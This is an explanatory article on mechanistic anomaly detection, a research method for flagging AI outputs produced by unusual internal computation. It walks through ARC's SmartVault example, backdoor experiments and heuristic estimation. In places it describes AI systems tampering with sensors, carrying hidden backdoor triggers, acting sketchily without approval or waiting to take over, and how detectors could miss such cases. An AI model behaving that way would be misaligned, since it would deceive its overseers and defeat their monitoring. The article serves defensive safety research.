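# Mechanistic anomaly detection: flagging unusual computation in AI models without interpreting it

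## The problem: telling a good result from one that only looks good

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is an AI safety approach to detecting when a model gives an output that looks fine but gives it for the wrong reason. A detector compares the model's internal activity on a new input with its activity on trusted examples, and flags the input if the model seems to have reached its output by a different internal route. Nobody has to describe the bad route beforehand or say what the parts of the model mean. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works mostly on the theory of AI alignment, proposed the idea in 2022. ARC's version is ambitious and still has no working algorithm. Other researchers have used standard statistics to build much simpler detectors that run on real models, but their performance depends heavily on the model and the task.

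The models are neural networks, which turn an input, such as an image or a text, into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations. Training sets the constants in those operations, called weights, which then stay the same for every input. The intermediate results, called activations, number in the thousands or millions and change with the input. A "mechanism" or "internal route" is, loosely, a pattern in how the weights turn an input into activations and the activations into an output. Defining this more precisely is a large part of the difficulty.

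### A diamond, a camera and a predictor

ARC came to the idea through a thought experiment. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which uses sensors and actuators to protect a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work the actuators, so an AI system works them. The system is built around a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera would record if the vault carried out those actions. People rate some of these videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and a search procedure goes through many action sequences and picks one whose predicted video should rate well.

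The search selects for good videos, but a good video is only evidence that the diamond is safe. One long sequence of actuator commands might lock a door in front of the thief, while another might let the thief walk out with the diamond as a picture of it hangs in front of the camera. If the two predicted videos match, human raters will give them the same rating, because they can't follow the commands well enough to tell the difference.

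Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install more cameras, but they don't want to depend on that. It may stop working once the plans become sophisticated enough, and it leaves the owner in an arms race with their own security system.

They turn to the predictor because it predicted the video correctly. Suppose the thief puts up a fake screen, which later rips and shows the empty pedestal behind it. A model that correctly forecasts the rip must have represented the screen somewhere in its computation. The model "knows" about the tampering in the sense that its computation contains this information and its prediction depends on it. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, but argue they can make progress without one because the cases that worry them are so clear-cut. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting this information out of the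 model.

### Why asking the model may not be enough

One could ask the predictor directly by attaching a second output, a "reporter", that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. People would train the reporter on situations where they are sure of the answer, such as when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering would be obvious, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder situations.

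Christiano and colleagues describe two different reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal variables into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's location and answers accordingly. The *human simulator* instead works out what a person would conclude from watching the predicted video.

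Both reporters give the same answers on the training questions, because people's conclusions about those questions are correct. They therefore get the same loss, the error score that training tries to reduce, and nothing in the data favours the honest one. They give different answers only when the tampering is good enough to fool a person, which is when the owner needs the reporter most. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds, one where the diamond is safe and one where someone has stolen it and hacked the camera to show it in place. The observations are identical, so the human simulator has to give the same answers in both. Labelling mistakes make the problem worse, because the human simulator copies them and scores well, while the direct translator is penalised for answering correctly.

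Better labels only partly solve this problem. Suppose the person who operates the vault also writes the labels, and tries to fool other people who are watching. The operator knows which software flaw they exploited, so a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer will now get some answers wrong. But a reporter that imitates a viewer who checks every flaw a human operator could have thought of will still answer correctly. It will then miss an attack that corrupts the computer's memory through a fact about transistors that no human knows. Christiano and colleagues also consider AI assistants that expand what people understand, and find a similar gap beyond what people can understand with that help.

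This argument is about what training could produce. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter would emerge, and a direct translator may be easier to learn. But they want a method that works even if that isn't so, and training on human judgements fails by that standard.

### Looking for the normal reason

The 2022 proposal does not use a reporter. In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Paul Christiano describes joint work with Mark Xu that starts from a set of situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and actually does. On these inputs, the predictor's output has a very specific pattern: millions of pixels together depict a diamond, the views from different cameras agree, and it looks like the same diamond from one moment to the next. Something about the weights and the inputs must produce this pattern, and Christiano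 calls it the normal reason. For a predictor that works like a physics simulation, the normal reason might be that the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms.

The predicted video for a new input again shows a diamond. The method checks whether the normal reason also explains this prediction.

Christiano describes several heists to show how a diamond could still appear on camera, but not for the normal reason. A robber might swap the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, so that the image stays the same only because the fake is a good copy. Or the robber might tamper with the cameras, so that they no longer receive light reflected from the diamond. Even a replica that matches the diamond atom for atom would break the normal explanation, which is that the atoms stay put because small disturbances are too weak to move them. In this case there was an enormous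 disturbance, carefully engineered to leave everything looking as before. Christiano suggests that if a robber somehow kept the diamond on camera for the normal reason, it would be fair to say that they hadn't stolen it.

This avoids the human simulator problem because no part of the method learns to imitate human answers. But people still have to vouch for the trusted examples, and if some of those involve tampering, tampering counts as a normal reason. The plan also needs a precise definition of "reason". ARC did not have one in 2022 and has looked for one in formal explanations built on statistical estimates. Christiano described the outline as a "vague hope".

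### The task in symbols

Stripped of diamonds, the task starts with a function $f: X \to \mathbb{R}$, which takes an input and returns a number. Christiano thinks of $f$ as an AI model combined with some property of its output, such as whether the predicted video shows a safe diamond. There is a trusted set $D$, on which $f(x)$ varies around its average $\mathbb{E}[f]$. Then a new input $x^*$ arrives, and the problem is to say how much of the difference

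$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from the reasons that explain the variation on $D$, and how much comes from something new.

Suppose an image classifier's score $f$ for the label "airplane" averages 2 over the trusted images, and a new image scores 10. Wings and a fuselage, which also raise the score on trusted images, might account for nearly all of the 8-point difference or nearly none of it.

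Researchers usually set up experiments as classification tasks. A post on empirical work by Erik Jenner and collaborators describes a function $f$, a distribution of trusted inputs on which $f$ is assumed to behave normally, and a distribution of untrusted inputs that the detector must sort into normal and anomalous. The detector's developers may see some untrusted inputs, but they aren't told which ones are anomalous. If they were, they could train an ordinary classifier on examples of both kinds. In the vault example, nobody can provide these labels reliably, because people would label a theft that fools everybody "safe".

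Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, assume the defender has even less information. The defender receives a trained network and has its weights and a small trusted set, but knows nothing about the training data or process. For each new input, the defender must decide whether the output comes from mechanisms consistent with the trusted set or from mechanisms absent from it.

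The task is less well defined than the notation makes it look, because there is no generally accepted definition of an "anomalous mechanism". Jenner thinks finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem. In practice, people either decide by intuition which inputs count as anomalous or plant an anomalous mechanism in a model themselves.

### Unusual mechanisms, inputs and outputs

Anomaly detection is much older than ARC's version. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu describes a factory that measures its widgets and throws out any that lie several standard deviations from the average, without knowing exactly what is wrong with them. This works when the fault shows up in the measurements. The equivalent in the vault would be an unusual *output*, such as a predicted video of an empty pedestal, which people could reject without a special detector.

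A model can process an unusual *input* with a normal mechanism. In Xu's example, a model that has learned to add receives two numbers larger than any it has processed before. If it adds them with its usual algorithm, the mechanism is normal and the detector should not flag the input.

Keenan and colleagues give an example of an unusual *mechanism*. An image classifier may output "airplane" because it responds to the features of an airplane, or because someone added a small checkerboard pattern to the image and the network has a hidden rule that labels images with that pattern "airplane". The output is the same ordinary label in both cases.

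However, a checkerboard is unusual in a photograph, so a detector could catch this case just by noticing an unfamiliar input. Some of Christiano's other examples better separate unusual computation from unfamiliar input. For example, a language model might write that a character in a story screams because the model represents the character as scared, or because it represents the character as excited, and the story can look ordinary in either case.

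The confusion has already affected experiments. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) worked with models trained to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when the name is Bob. A detector could do well on the original data by recognising the name, so they replaced the two names with sixteen "Alice-like" and sixteen "Bob-like" ones, and kept the names in the test prompts out of the trusted set. The detector they used in this comparison improved on only one dataset and did much worse on many, so some of its earlier success seems to have come from recognising the name.

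Difficulty can mislead a detector in the same way. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses only Alice's easy questions as the trusted set, because in practice people may have trustworthy answers only for easy cases. It then tests the detector on hard questions from both Alice and Bob. Every test input is therefore out of distribution (unlike the trusted data), and the detector has to flag inputs where the model uses the faulty rule without flagging others just because they are hard.

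Mechanistic anomaly detection needs a standard for how different a computation must be to count as a different mechanism. If mechanisms are described too finely, a model is flagged when it sees the date 2024 for the first time. Filan raised the opposite problem with Xu, using the example of someone learning chess, who has to think about things like tempo for the first time but at a high enough level is reasoning as they always have. Filan argued that if mechanisms are described that broadly, "wait until it is possible to take over" is also a single mechanism, which covers both the waiting and the takeover. Xu called the objection extremely valid.

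### Backdoors, AUROC, and online and offline detection

Most experiments in this field use backdoors. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* defines a backdoor as a modification that makes a model behave differently on inputs that activate a secret trigger, but leaves its behaviour on ordinary inputs mostly unchanged. The checkerboard is a trigger. In language models, a trigger can be a phrase, a combination of phrases, or a topic. A common way to plant a backdoor is to add training examples that pair the trigger with the answer the attacker wants. The detector has to recognise triggering inputs as they arrive, which Christiano expects to be radically easier than inspecting a model to work out whether it has a backdoor.

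Researchers usually test detectors on backdoored models because they can't reliably obtain models that deceive people without being made to. A backdoor is easy to plant, and whoever plants it knows exactly which inputs trigger it, so they can check whether the detector flags the right ones.

Detectors are usually graded by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A detector gives each input a score, with higher scores meaning more suspicious, and the AUROC is the probability that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one. Suppose three normal inputs score 1, 2 and 4, and two anomalous inputs score 3 and 5. There are six ways to pair an anomalous input with a normal one. The anomalous input that scored 5 scores higher than all three normal ones, and the one that scored 3 scores higher than two of them, so the detector ranks 5 of the 6 pairs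 correctly and its AUROC is about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

AUROC measures only ranking, but using the detector requires picking a threshold. In the example, any threshold low enough to catch both anomalies also flags the normal input that scored 4, which is a false positive. Even a low rate of false positives matters a great deal when anomalies are rare. If one input in a million is anomalous, a detector that catches every anomaly and wrongly flags 1% of normal inputs will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real anomaly.

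Detection can also be online or offline, depending on what data the detector has. In *online* detection, it learns only from the trusted set and must classify each new input as it arrives. In *offline* detection, it can also use a collected batch of untrusted inputs. The *mad research update* from EleutherAI, the research group where Johnston and Belrose work, specifies that the offline detector is told which inputs are trusted but not which are anomalous. The batch helps because anomalies may resemble one another. If many untrusted inputs differ from the trusted ones in the same direction, that direction stands out even when no single input looks very strange. Johnston and colleagues compare the offline setting to a situation where people can tolerate some failures and improve the detector as they go. They compare the online setting to one where people have to catch the bad behaviour the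 first time it happens, so protecting a vault with one diamond in it requires online detection.

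## Why a detector can leave a model's components unlabelled

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse engineer neural networks and work out what each part computes. If we understood the SmartVault's predictor this well, we could catch a theft by finding the part that represents a screen in front of the camera and checking whether it was active. But nobody understands a large model this well, and some of what large models do may be too complicated for anyone to follow. In *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection*, Jenner (2024) argues that a detector can work with much less understanding of the model.

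Jenner starts by lowering the goal from preventing all bad behaviour to flagging outputs that the AI produces for unusual reasons. Some flagged outputs will be harmless, but he hopes that, with the right notion of "unusual reasons", every bad output will be flagged. People could then discard the flagged outputs or use the detector as a training signal, and tolerate the false positives as long as there weren't too many.

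### A network with three world states

Jenner simplifies the predictor to two steps. The network first computes its best guess at the state of the vault: the diamond is safe, a thief has stolen it and put up a screen that shows a diamond, or a thief has stolen it and there is no screen. It then computes the camera image from that state. The first two states lead to the same image.

People who look at the network see a large number of weights rather than these states. Working out what all the weights do would be hard, especially for someone who doesn't know how a thief could tamper with the camera. So they study the network only on inputs where they are sure there is no tampering, perhaps because they wrote the action sequences themselves and know what each one does. They work out how the network represents a safe diamond and an open theft, and how it turns those representations into an image.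 They ignore the other parts they notice, because those never seem to matter on these inputs.

This partial understanding is enough to detect the screen. On a clean input, people can explain each value in the part they understand from the values that feed into it. On an input with a screen, the image shows a diamond that nothing in that part explains. People can't say what the rest of the network did, but they can tell that it affected the image, which it had never done before.

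A numerical example shows how little this depends on understanding. Suppose each of the three states has a unit that is 1 if the network predicts that state and 0 otherwise, and the image shows a diamond if the "safe" unit or the "screen" unit is 1. The screen unit is 0 on every clean input. For a new input, the detector sets the screen unit to 0 and recomputes the image. If the diamond is safe, the image stays the same. If there is a screen, the recomputed image has no diamond but the network's real output does, so the detector flags the input.

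The check works the same way if the units are simply named 17, 42 and 60. Unit 42 was 0 on every trusted input, and on the new input the output depends on its being 1. So the detector needs a subgraph, meaning some of the network's units and the connections between them, that accounts for the output on the trusted set, but it doesn't need labels for the units.

### Testing a circuit by swapping activations

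In the toy network, we already know which units belong in the subgraph. For a real network, somebody has to propose a subgraph, usually called a circuit, and then test whether it accounts for the behaviour. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from a non-profit AI safety lab, describes one such test. If a proposed circuit is right, many of the network's activations should be interchangeable between inputs. Causal scrubbing swaps these activations and measures how well the network still performs.

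In one of the post's examples, a network receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that unit A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, unit B does the same for the second number, and unit D combines the two checks with an "or". Unit C and the third number supposedly don't matter. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number greater than 3, so if the hypothesis is right, we can run the network on the first input with A's activation from the second. We can't do this with B, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 isn't. C's activation can come from any input.

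The full algorithm makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows in one run. It starts at the output and works backwards. For each unit in the circuit, it picks a random input from the dataset that agrees with the original input on what that unit supposedly computes, then does the same for the units that feed into it. Units outside the circuit get their activations from random inputs. The algorithm then compares the loss of this "scrubbed" network with the loss of the original.

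Many researchers test a component by setting it to zero or to its average value. Redwood Research argue that this tests the wrong claim, because a network may need a component to have typical values even if it uses none of the information in them. Setting the component to zero can also push the network into a state it never normally reaches. Replacing its activation with one from another real input keeps the values typical but removes the information about the present input.

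Redwood Research tried the method on a small model that checks whether parentheses balance. They scored each hypothesis on a scale where 100% is the normal model's loss and 0% is the loss with randomly shuffled labels. Their most detailed hypothesis recovered 72% of the performance, and two less detailed ones recovered 84% and 88%. They also tested a common account of "induction", in which a model that has seen A followed by B predicts B when A appears again. In a two-layer model, this account recovered only 35%, but it recovered 86% after they expanded it to include more routes for information to flow through the circuit.

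### From a scrubbed loss to an anomaly score

Jenner suggests turning this test into a detector. An automated search looks for a circuit with a good scrubbed loss on the trusted set $D$. When a new input $x^*$ arrives, the detector scrubs the network on that input and compares the result with what is usual:

$$s(x^*) = L_{\text{scrub}}(x^*) - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[L_{\text{scrub}}(x)\right]$$

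Here $L_{\text{scrub}}$ is the loss after the swaps. A high $s$ means the circuit explains the new input much worse than it explains the trusted ones. In the toy network, scrubbing would replace unit 42's value of 1 with a 0 from a clean input. The diamond would vanish from the image and the loss would rise sharply.

Causal scrubbing needs a rule for which inputs count as equivalent at each unit. In Redwood Research's experiments, these rules came from human interpretations such as "greater than 3", but the algorithm only uses them to sort inputs into groups, so the groups don't need names. Redwood Research say much of their interest came from uses where no person or AI has to understand the explanation, such as ELK. In its 2022 proposal, the Alignment Research Center also names causal scrubbing as a possible definition of "explanation", alongside its own candidate, heuristic arguments, and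 expects both to run into similar difficulties.

Many circuits can pass the test on the trusted set. In the toy network, a circuit that includes unit 42 does as well on that set as one that leaves it out, because the unit is always 0 there. But the larger circuit also explains the image when there is a screen, so a detector that used it would miss the theft. A detector that used the whole network as its explanation would never flag anything, because the network explains itself perfectly. Erik Jenner and collaborators, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, suggest searching for an explanation separately for each new input. The detector flags the input if the search finds any explanation that works on the trusted data but fails on that input.

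A bad circuit can also score well. For example, a network might use a shortcut that only sometimes applies, and have another part that suppresses the shortcut when it doesn't. On inputs where the shortcut does apply, the suppressing part only interferes, so a circuit that omits it can score well despite leaving out something the network does. The method also takes a lot of computation, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

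Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the post, has since said that its main contribution was negative results about interpretability, which led Redwood's team to drop that line of work a few months later. He doubts that anyone has ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy. In another comment, the team says it is confused about what the percentages mean, and whether a low one means that an explanation is basically wrong or mostly right but missing some minor factors.

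If a circuit leaves out much of what the network does on ordinary inputs, the scrubbed loss will vary for reasons unrelated to tampering, and a detector has to distinguish the anomaly from that variation. But a detector doesn't need a complete explanation, only one that fails noticeably more on bad inputs than on good ones. The same comment proposes judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as telling apart different mechanisms in a model, which is very close to an anomaly detector's task.

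### Splitting a network into mechanisms

Jenner says that finding a circuit this way is "easier said than done", partly because it isn't clear what space of circuits to search. The toy network had a separate unit for the screen, but in a real network one neuron might help to produce images of both real and fake diamonds. No set of neurons would then include one mechanism and exclude the other. The same problem arises with whole layers and with attention heads, which move information between positions in a text.

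A popular alternative is sparse dictionary learning, which describes the activations on each input as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, object that it doesn't split a network into functional components. An active feature shows that some information is present, but not which computation produced it or what the network does with it. The network might compute many of the same features for a safe diamond and a theft, including those for the picture of the diamond, but through different mechanisms. A list of active features wouldn't show which mechanisms were active, though features can still be useful inputs for a statistical detector.

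Bushnaq and his co-authors split up the weights instead. A layer's weights form a matrix $W$, and their method writes it approximately as a sum of very simple matrices, each the product of two vectors:

$$W \approx \sum_{c} \vec{U}_c \vec{V}_c^{\top}$$

The pieces have to add up to the original weights, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input. The method gives each piece $c$ a "causal importance" $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1 for each input $x$, then multiplies the piece by a random number between $g_c(x)$ and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays as it is, while a piece with importance 0 can shrink by any amount, even to zero. Training pushes the importances down but also penalises any change in the network's output, so a piece should keep a high importance only if the network uses it on that input.

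The method recovered the known mechanisms in several toy models, but nobody had scaled it to realistic models. It also splits a mechanism that spans several layers into separate pieces, which somebody then has to group together.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied the method to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. As well as reducing supposedly unimportant pieces at random, their version searches for the combination whose removal does the most damage, and trains the decomposition to withstand that removal. The resulting pieces were usually interpretable, and some described computations spread over several attention heads. The team also used them to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. They introduced a way to group pieces into larger components, but found that the pieces mostly made sense without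 grouping.

A detector could use this decomposition by recording which pieces the model needs on trusted inputs, then flagging any new input on which the model needs a piece it didn't need before. Nobody would have to label the pieces. The decomposition wouldn't have to isolate the tampering mechanism neatly, as long as it separated the normal mechanisms from everything else. But the 2026 paper uses its pieces to study and edit the model rather than to detect anomalies, and its model is far smaller than the ones people worry about. It also relies on a learned function to predict each piece's importance, because measuring importance directly would take too much computation, and these predictions could be wrong on strange inputs. A detector could partly guard against such errors by removing the pieces predicted to be unneeded and checking whether the output changes.

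In a footnote, Bushnaq and colleagues also raise a more basic doubt about whether separate mechanisms exist at all in non-toy networks. If a network used all of its machinery about equally on every input, Jenner's argument would have no subgraph to apply to.

### Where people still supply the meaning

Even when the components are unlabelled, people have to choose the trusted set, which requires an idea of what counts as tampering and some way to be sure it didn't happen. They also have to choose which property of the output needs explaining. If they chose the brightness of the image rather than whether the diamond appears safe, the detector would learn the normal reasons for brightness, and might flag a broken lamp and miss a theft.

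Jenner illustrates both choices with a small company made up entirely of AIs. Its owner wants them to make money without doing anything illegal or sketchy, such as starting up extra data centres without approval, and a human auditor checks on them. An extra output attached to the AI predicts the auditor's verdict, and this prediction is the output property. The trusted set is a few cases where people watched the company closely enough to be sure that it didn't try to fool the auditor. In those cases, a satisfied auditor means that the company did nothing too bad. If the AIs tamper with documents, a good verdict depends partly on the auditor failing to notice, which was not a reason for the good verdicts in the trusted set.

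People also have to decide what a flag means. In ARC's example, a diamond can appear safe on camera because nobody tries to steal it, because a clever defence stops a robber, or because a robber tampers with the sensors. If the trusted set contains no robbery attempts, the clever defence is also a new mechanism. The detector may flag it as strongly as the tampering, even though it is what the owner wants from the AI.

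The owner could reject every flagged plan, which is safe but loses some of the AI's best ideas. Or people could look at what caused the flag. Jenner and his collaborators point out that many detectors can show which aspect of the activations was unusual, such as an unusually large value in one direction. Researchers could then try to interpret just that aspect. This requires some labelling, but only of whatever caused the flag, which is much less work than labelling the whole model.

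### The circuit might be the human simulator

A reader of Jenner's post objected that a circuit search might find the wrong circuit. If the model judges the vault as ELK's human simulator does, by what a viewer would conclude, then the search would return the human simulator as the normal circuit, because that is how the model reaches its answer on the trusted inputs. A theft that fools people would go through the same circuit, so the detector would not flag it. If the components were labelled, somebody might notice suspicious features to do with human viewers in what otherwise looks like a circuit that works well.

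Causal scrubbing wouldn't catch the mistake. It can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset, because they sort the inputs into the same groups. On a trusted set, "the diamond is there" and "a person would think the diamond is there" always occur together.

Jenner agreed that this difficulty was important and that he had glossed over it. His answer depends on whether people could find the tampering if they tried hard enough.

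If they could, they could put that effort into many different inputs and build a trusted set so broad that they wouldn't mind if the detector flagged everything outside it. The detector would no longer have to pick out which unfamiliar inputs are harmless, so finding the ideal circuit would matter less. Jenner thinks this would already be useful, mainly against failures that are rare but very damaging.

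If people couldn't find the tampering even with a lot of effort, the trusted set can only contain easier cases. A detector that flagged everything unfamiliar would flag every hard case, including the good ones. It therefore has to accept some unfamiliar inputs as normal, and a human-simulator circuit would then let thefts through. Jenner says this case needs an extra ingredient, which could be interpretability. He also points to two alternatives, a training method that Redwood Research tried on measurement tampering and an idea of Christiano's. Both depend on assumptions about what networks tend to learn, and Jenner is far from confident that they will work. He considers solving the problem through interpretability speculative too, at least for the foreseeable future, and likes having both kinds of approach because they might not fail together.

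Christiano's idea is apparently the one in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposal that uses two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. A single sensor gives no way to pick out "the diamond is safe" from the other steps that lead to the reading, but with two, one can look for the earliest point where the routes to both readings meet. Whether nobody tries to steal the diamond or a new kind of defence stops a robber, both readings look normal because the diamond is there, so the detector can accept the defence even though it is new. But a robber who takes the diamond has to fake the camera image and the weight on the plate separately, and the readings then agree for a reason other than the diamond being there. Whether a detector could find that meeting point inside a real model depends on how its explanations work, and in 2022 ARC had mostly put the idea aside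 until it had settled that question.

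## Explaining a model's behaviour with statistical estimates

ARC's candidate for an explanation is a heuristic argument, a calculation that estimates a quantity from the way a system works and that people can revise when somebody points out something it missed. For the SmartVault's predictor, the quantity might be how often the predicted video shows a diamond. The argument would estimate that frequency from the predictor's weights and the kinds of input it receives. Mathematicians have long reasoned like this informally. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, asked whether anyone could write down exact rules for it.

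### Why ARC doesn't ask for proofs

A proof would also count as an explanation, since it derives a network's behaviour from its weights and doesn't have to be readable by humans. But Christiano and colleagues doubt that researchers can expect to prove even very simple properties of very small models.

A proof has to rule out every coincidence that could make its conclusion false, while an estimate only has to account for the ones people have noticed. For example, if 15 balls start on the left half of a frictionless pool table and roll off in random directions, we can treat them as independent and calculate that after 20 seconds each ball is almost exactly as likely to be on the left as on the right. Proving this kind of claim for a large system is much harder. The same reasoning would be completely wrong for a physical system in which life evolves, so a proof would in effect have to show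 that life is unlikely to arise there.

Many true statements may have no proof. Suppose a complicated function gives 0 or 1 for every whole number, with no apparent pattern. It is almost certain that for every n above 100, more than 1% of the first n outputs are 1s. A proof would have to use some structure in the function, and there may be none.

The other obvious method is to run the network on many random inputs and count the outputs. If a circuit outputs 1 on a thousand random inputs, that is very good evidence that it nearly always outputs 1. Christiano and colleagues accept that this is better evidence than a heuristic argument, because no overlooked consideration can undermine it. But sampling doesn't show what makes the circuit output 1. We would get the same result if someone had scrambled the circuit so thoroughly that nobody could follow it.

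ARC calls sampling "inductive" and looks for "deductive" estimates, which follow from the structure of the system. Its paper *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows how strict this requirement is with an example. A network takes inputs of $n$ bits, and the only available argument supports an estimate of 0 for its average output. An estimator then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A deductive estimator should answer $100/2^n$, because the output is known for only those 100 inputs and there is no known reason to expect the others to be similar. If the network does always output 1, that answer is badly wrong, but the estimator may change it only when given an explanation of why the output is always 1.

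This strictness makes sense for anomaly detection, which requires an explanation of why the diamond normally appears in the video, not just a count of how often it does.

A deductive argument can still be a poor explanation. One could prove that a circuit always outputs 1 by checking every input, but then each check works out for no apparent reason, and the result is as mysterious as before. Christiano and colleagues suggest a rough score for an argument $\pi$ about a claim $\varphi$:

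$$\log \widetilde{\mathbb{P}}(\varphi, \pi) - |\pi|$$

The first term is high if the claim looks likely given the argument, and the second subtracts the argument's length. They don't think this exact formula is right, since some steps are more surprising than others, but it shows why a long list of special cases scores badly.

### Assuming independence until someone shows a dependence

All these estimates rely on one default. If we know the averages of two quantities and nothing about how they are related, we guess that

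$$\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$$

The presumption of independence is the default assumption that two quantities are unrelated. Anyone can overturn it by showing that they are related.

For example, let $Z_1$, $Z_2$ and $Z_3$ be independent random numbers, each with variance 1, and let $X = Z_1 + Z_2$ and $Y = Z_1 + Z_3$. $X$ and $Y$ each have variance 2. If we want the variance of $X + Y$ and haven't looked at how the two are related, we treat them as independent and get $2 + 2 = 4$. Then someone points out that both contain $Z_1$, which gives them a covariance of 1:

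$$\text{Var}(X+Y) = \text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Y) + 2\,\text{Cov}(X,Y) = 2 + 2 + 2 = 6$$

This is the true value, because $X + Y = 2Z_1 + Z_2 + Z_3$ and doubling $Z_1$ multiplies its variance by four.

In number theory, this default can give a useful estimate even when nobody can calculate the true value. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability of about $1/\ln N$, so the default estimate of the probability that $x$ and $x+2$ are both prime is $1/\ln^2 N$. Mathematicians can then correct this estimate. If $x$ is an odd prime, then $x+2$ is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. The estimate strongly suggests that there are infinitely many such pairs, though nobody has proved it.

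The same default assumption of independence fails for $x$ and $x+1$. One of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only neighbouring primes. Yet the assumption gives the same first guess as before, and implies with probability 1 that there are infinitely many such pairs. That probability allows for chance variation in where the primes occur, but not for a dependence that nobody had noticed.

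Sometimes the dependence is hard to find. For $a^3 + b^3 = c^3$ in positive whole numbers, the default estimate predicts infinitely many solutions, with about three among numbers up to a million. A search finds none, which would happen by chance only about 5% of the time. A formula produces every large solution from a smaller one, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. The probability of a solution then drops from 1 to 0.

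### Carrying estimates through a network

To apply this to a network, we start with what we know about the inputs and work out what that implies about each layer in turn, without running the network on any particular input. Christiano and colleagues describe three versions, which differ in how much information they carry from one layer to the next.

Mean propagation carries only the average of each value. Covariance propagation also carries each value's variance and the covariance of each pair. Cumulant propagation adds interactions among three or more values. A cumulant measures how several values vary together beyond what smaller groups of them account for. The first cumulant of a value is its mean, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and a third-order cumulant, written $\kappa(a,b,c)$, is a three-way interaction. If the values follow a joint Gaussian distribution (a bell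 curve in several dimensions), all cumulants above the second order are zero.

When a network multiplies two values $a$ and $b$, the exact rules are:

$$\mathbb{E}[ab] = \mathbb{E}[a]\,\mathbb{E}[b] + \text{Cov}(a,b)$$

$$\text{Cov}(ab,c) = \mathbb{E}[a]\,\text{Cov}(b,c) + \mathbb{E}[b]\,\text{Cov}(a,c) + \kappa(a,b,c)$$

Mean propagation drops the covariance in the first rule. Covariance propagation keeps it but drops $\kappa(a,b,c)$ in the second, which amounts to assuming the values are jointly Gaussian.

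A toy network takes one input $z$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The first layer computes $h = z^2$, the second computes $g = h^2$, and the output is $y = gh$.

| Quantity | Mean propagation | Covariance propagation | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of $h$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of $g$ | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Covariance of $g$ and $h$ | dropped | 4 | 12 |
| Mean of $y$ | 0 | 7 | 15 |

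At the first step, mean propagation treats the two copies of $z$ in $z^2$ as independent, so it estimates the mean as $0 \times 0 = 0$, and the error carries through to the output. Covariance propagation gets the first two layers right but then underestimates the covariance of $g$ and $h$, because it treats $h$ as normally distributed. But $h$ is a square, so it is never negative and occasionally very large. Covariance propagation leaves out the third cumulant of $h$, which is 8. Including it raises the estimated covariance from 4 to 12 and the output estimate from 7 to 15.

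A realistic layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a simple non-linear function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The means and covariances of these sums follow exactly from those of the previous layer, so the errors come from the non-linear function.

Tracking every cumulant would avoid the errors but soon takes too much computation. A layer with 256 units has about 33,000 distinct variances and covariances, and about 2.8 million third-order cumulants. So the algorithm can also take a list of the cumulants worth tracking and treat the rest as zero. This list, which describes which relationships between activations matter, is a simple example of a heuristic argument about a network.

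Setting the rest to zero can produce nonsense. Suppose $U$, $V$ and $W$ each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the list includes the covariance of $U$ with $V$ and of $V$ with $W$, both 0.9, but leaves out that of $U$ with $W$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[(U - 2V + W)^2] = -1.2 + 2\,\text{Cov}(U,W)$$

and the algorithm sets the missing covariance to zero and estimates $-1.2$ for the average of a square, which can't be negative. Since $U$ and $W$ both follow $V$ closely, a better guess for their covariance is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, which gives 0.42. For covariances, one can avoid the problem by tracking all of them. But the same thing happens with higher-order cumulants, where Christiano and colleagues know of no fix that avoids an exponential slowdown. Replacing negative estimates with zero would stop the absurd answers, but it would throw away the information behind them.

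### What a good estimator should do

Christiano and colleagues write $\widetilde{\mathbb{E}}(X, \pi_1, \ldots, \pi_n)$ for the estimate of $X$ after an estimator has read the arguments $\pi_1$ to $\pi_n$. They list six properties that it should have. The estimate of a constant should be that constant, and estimates should be linear:

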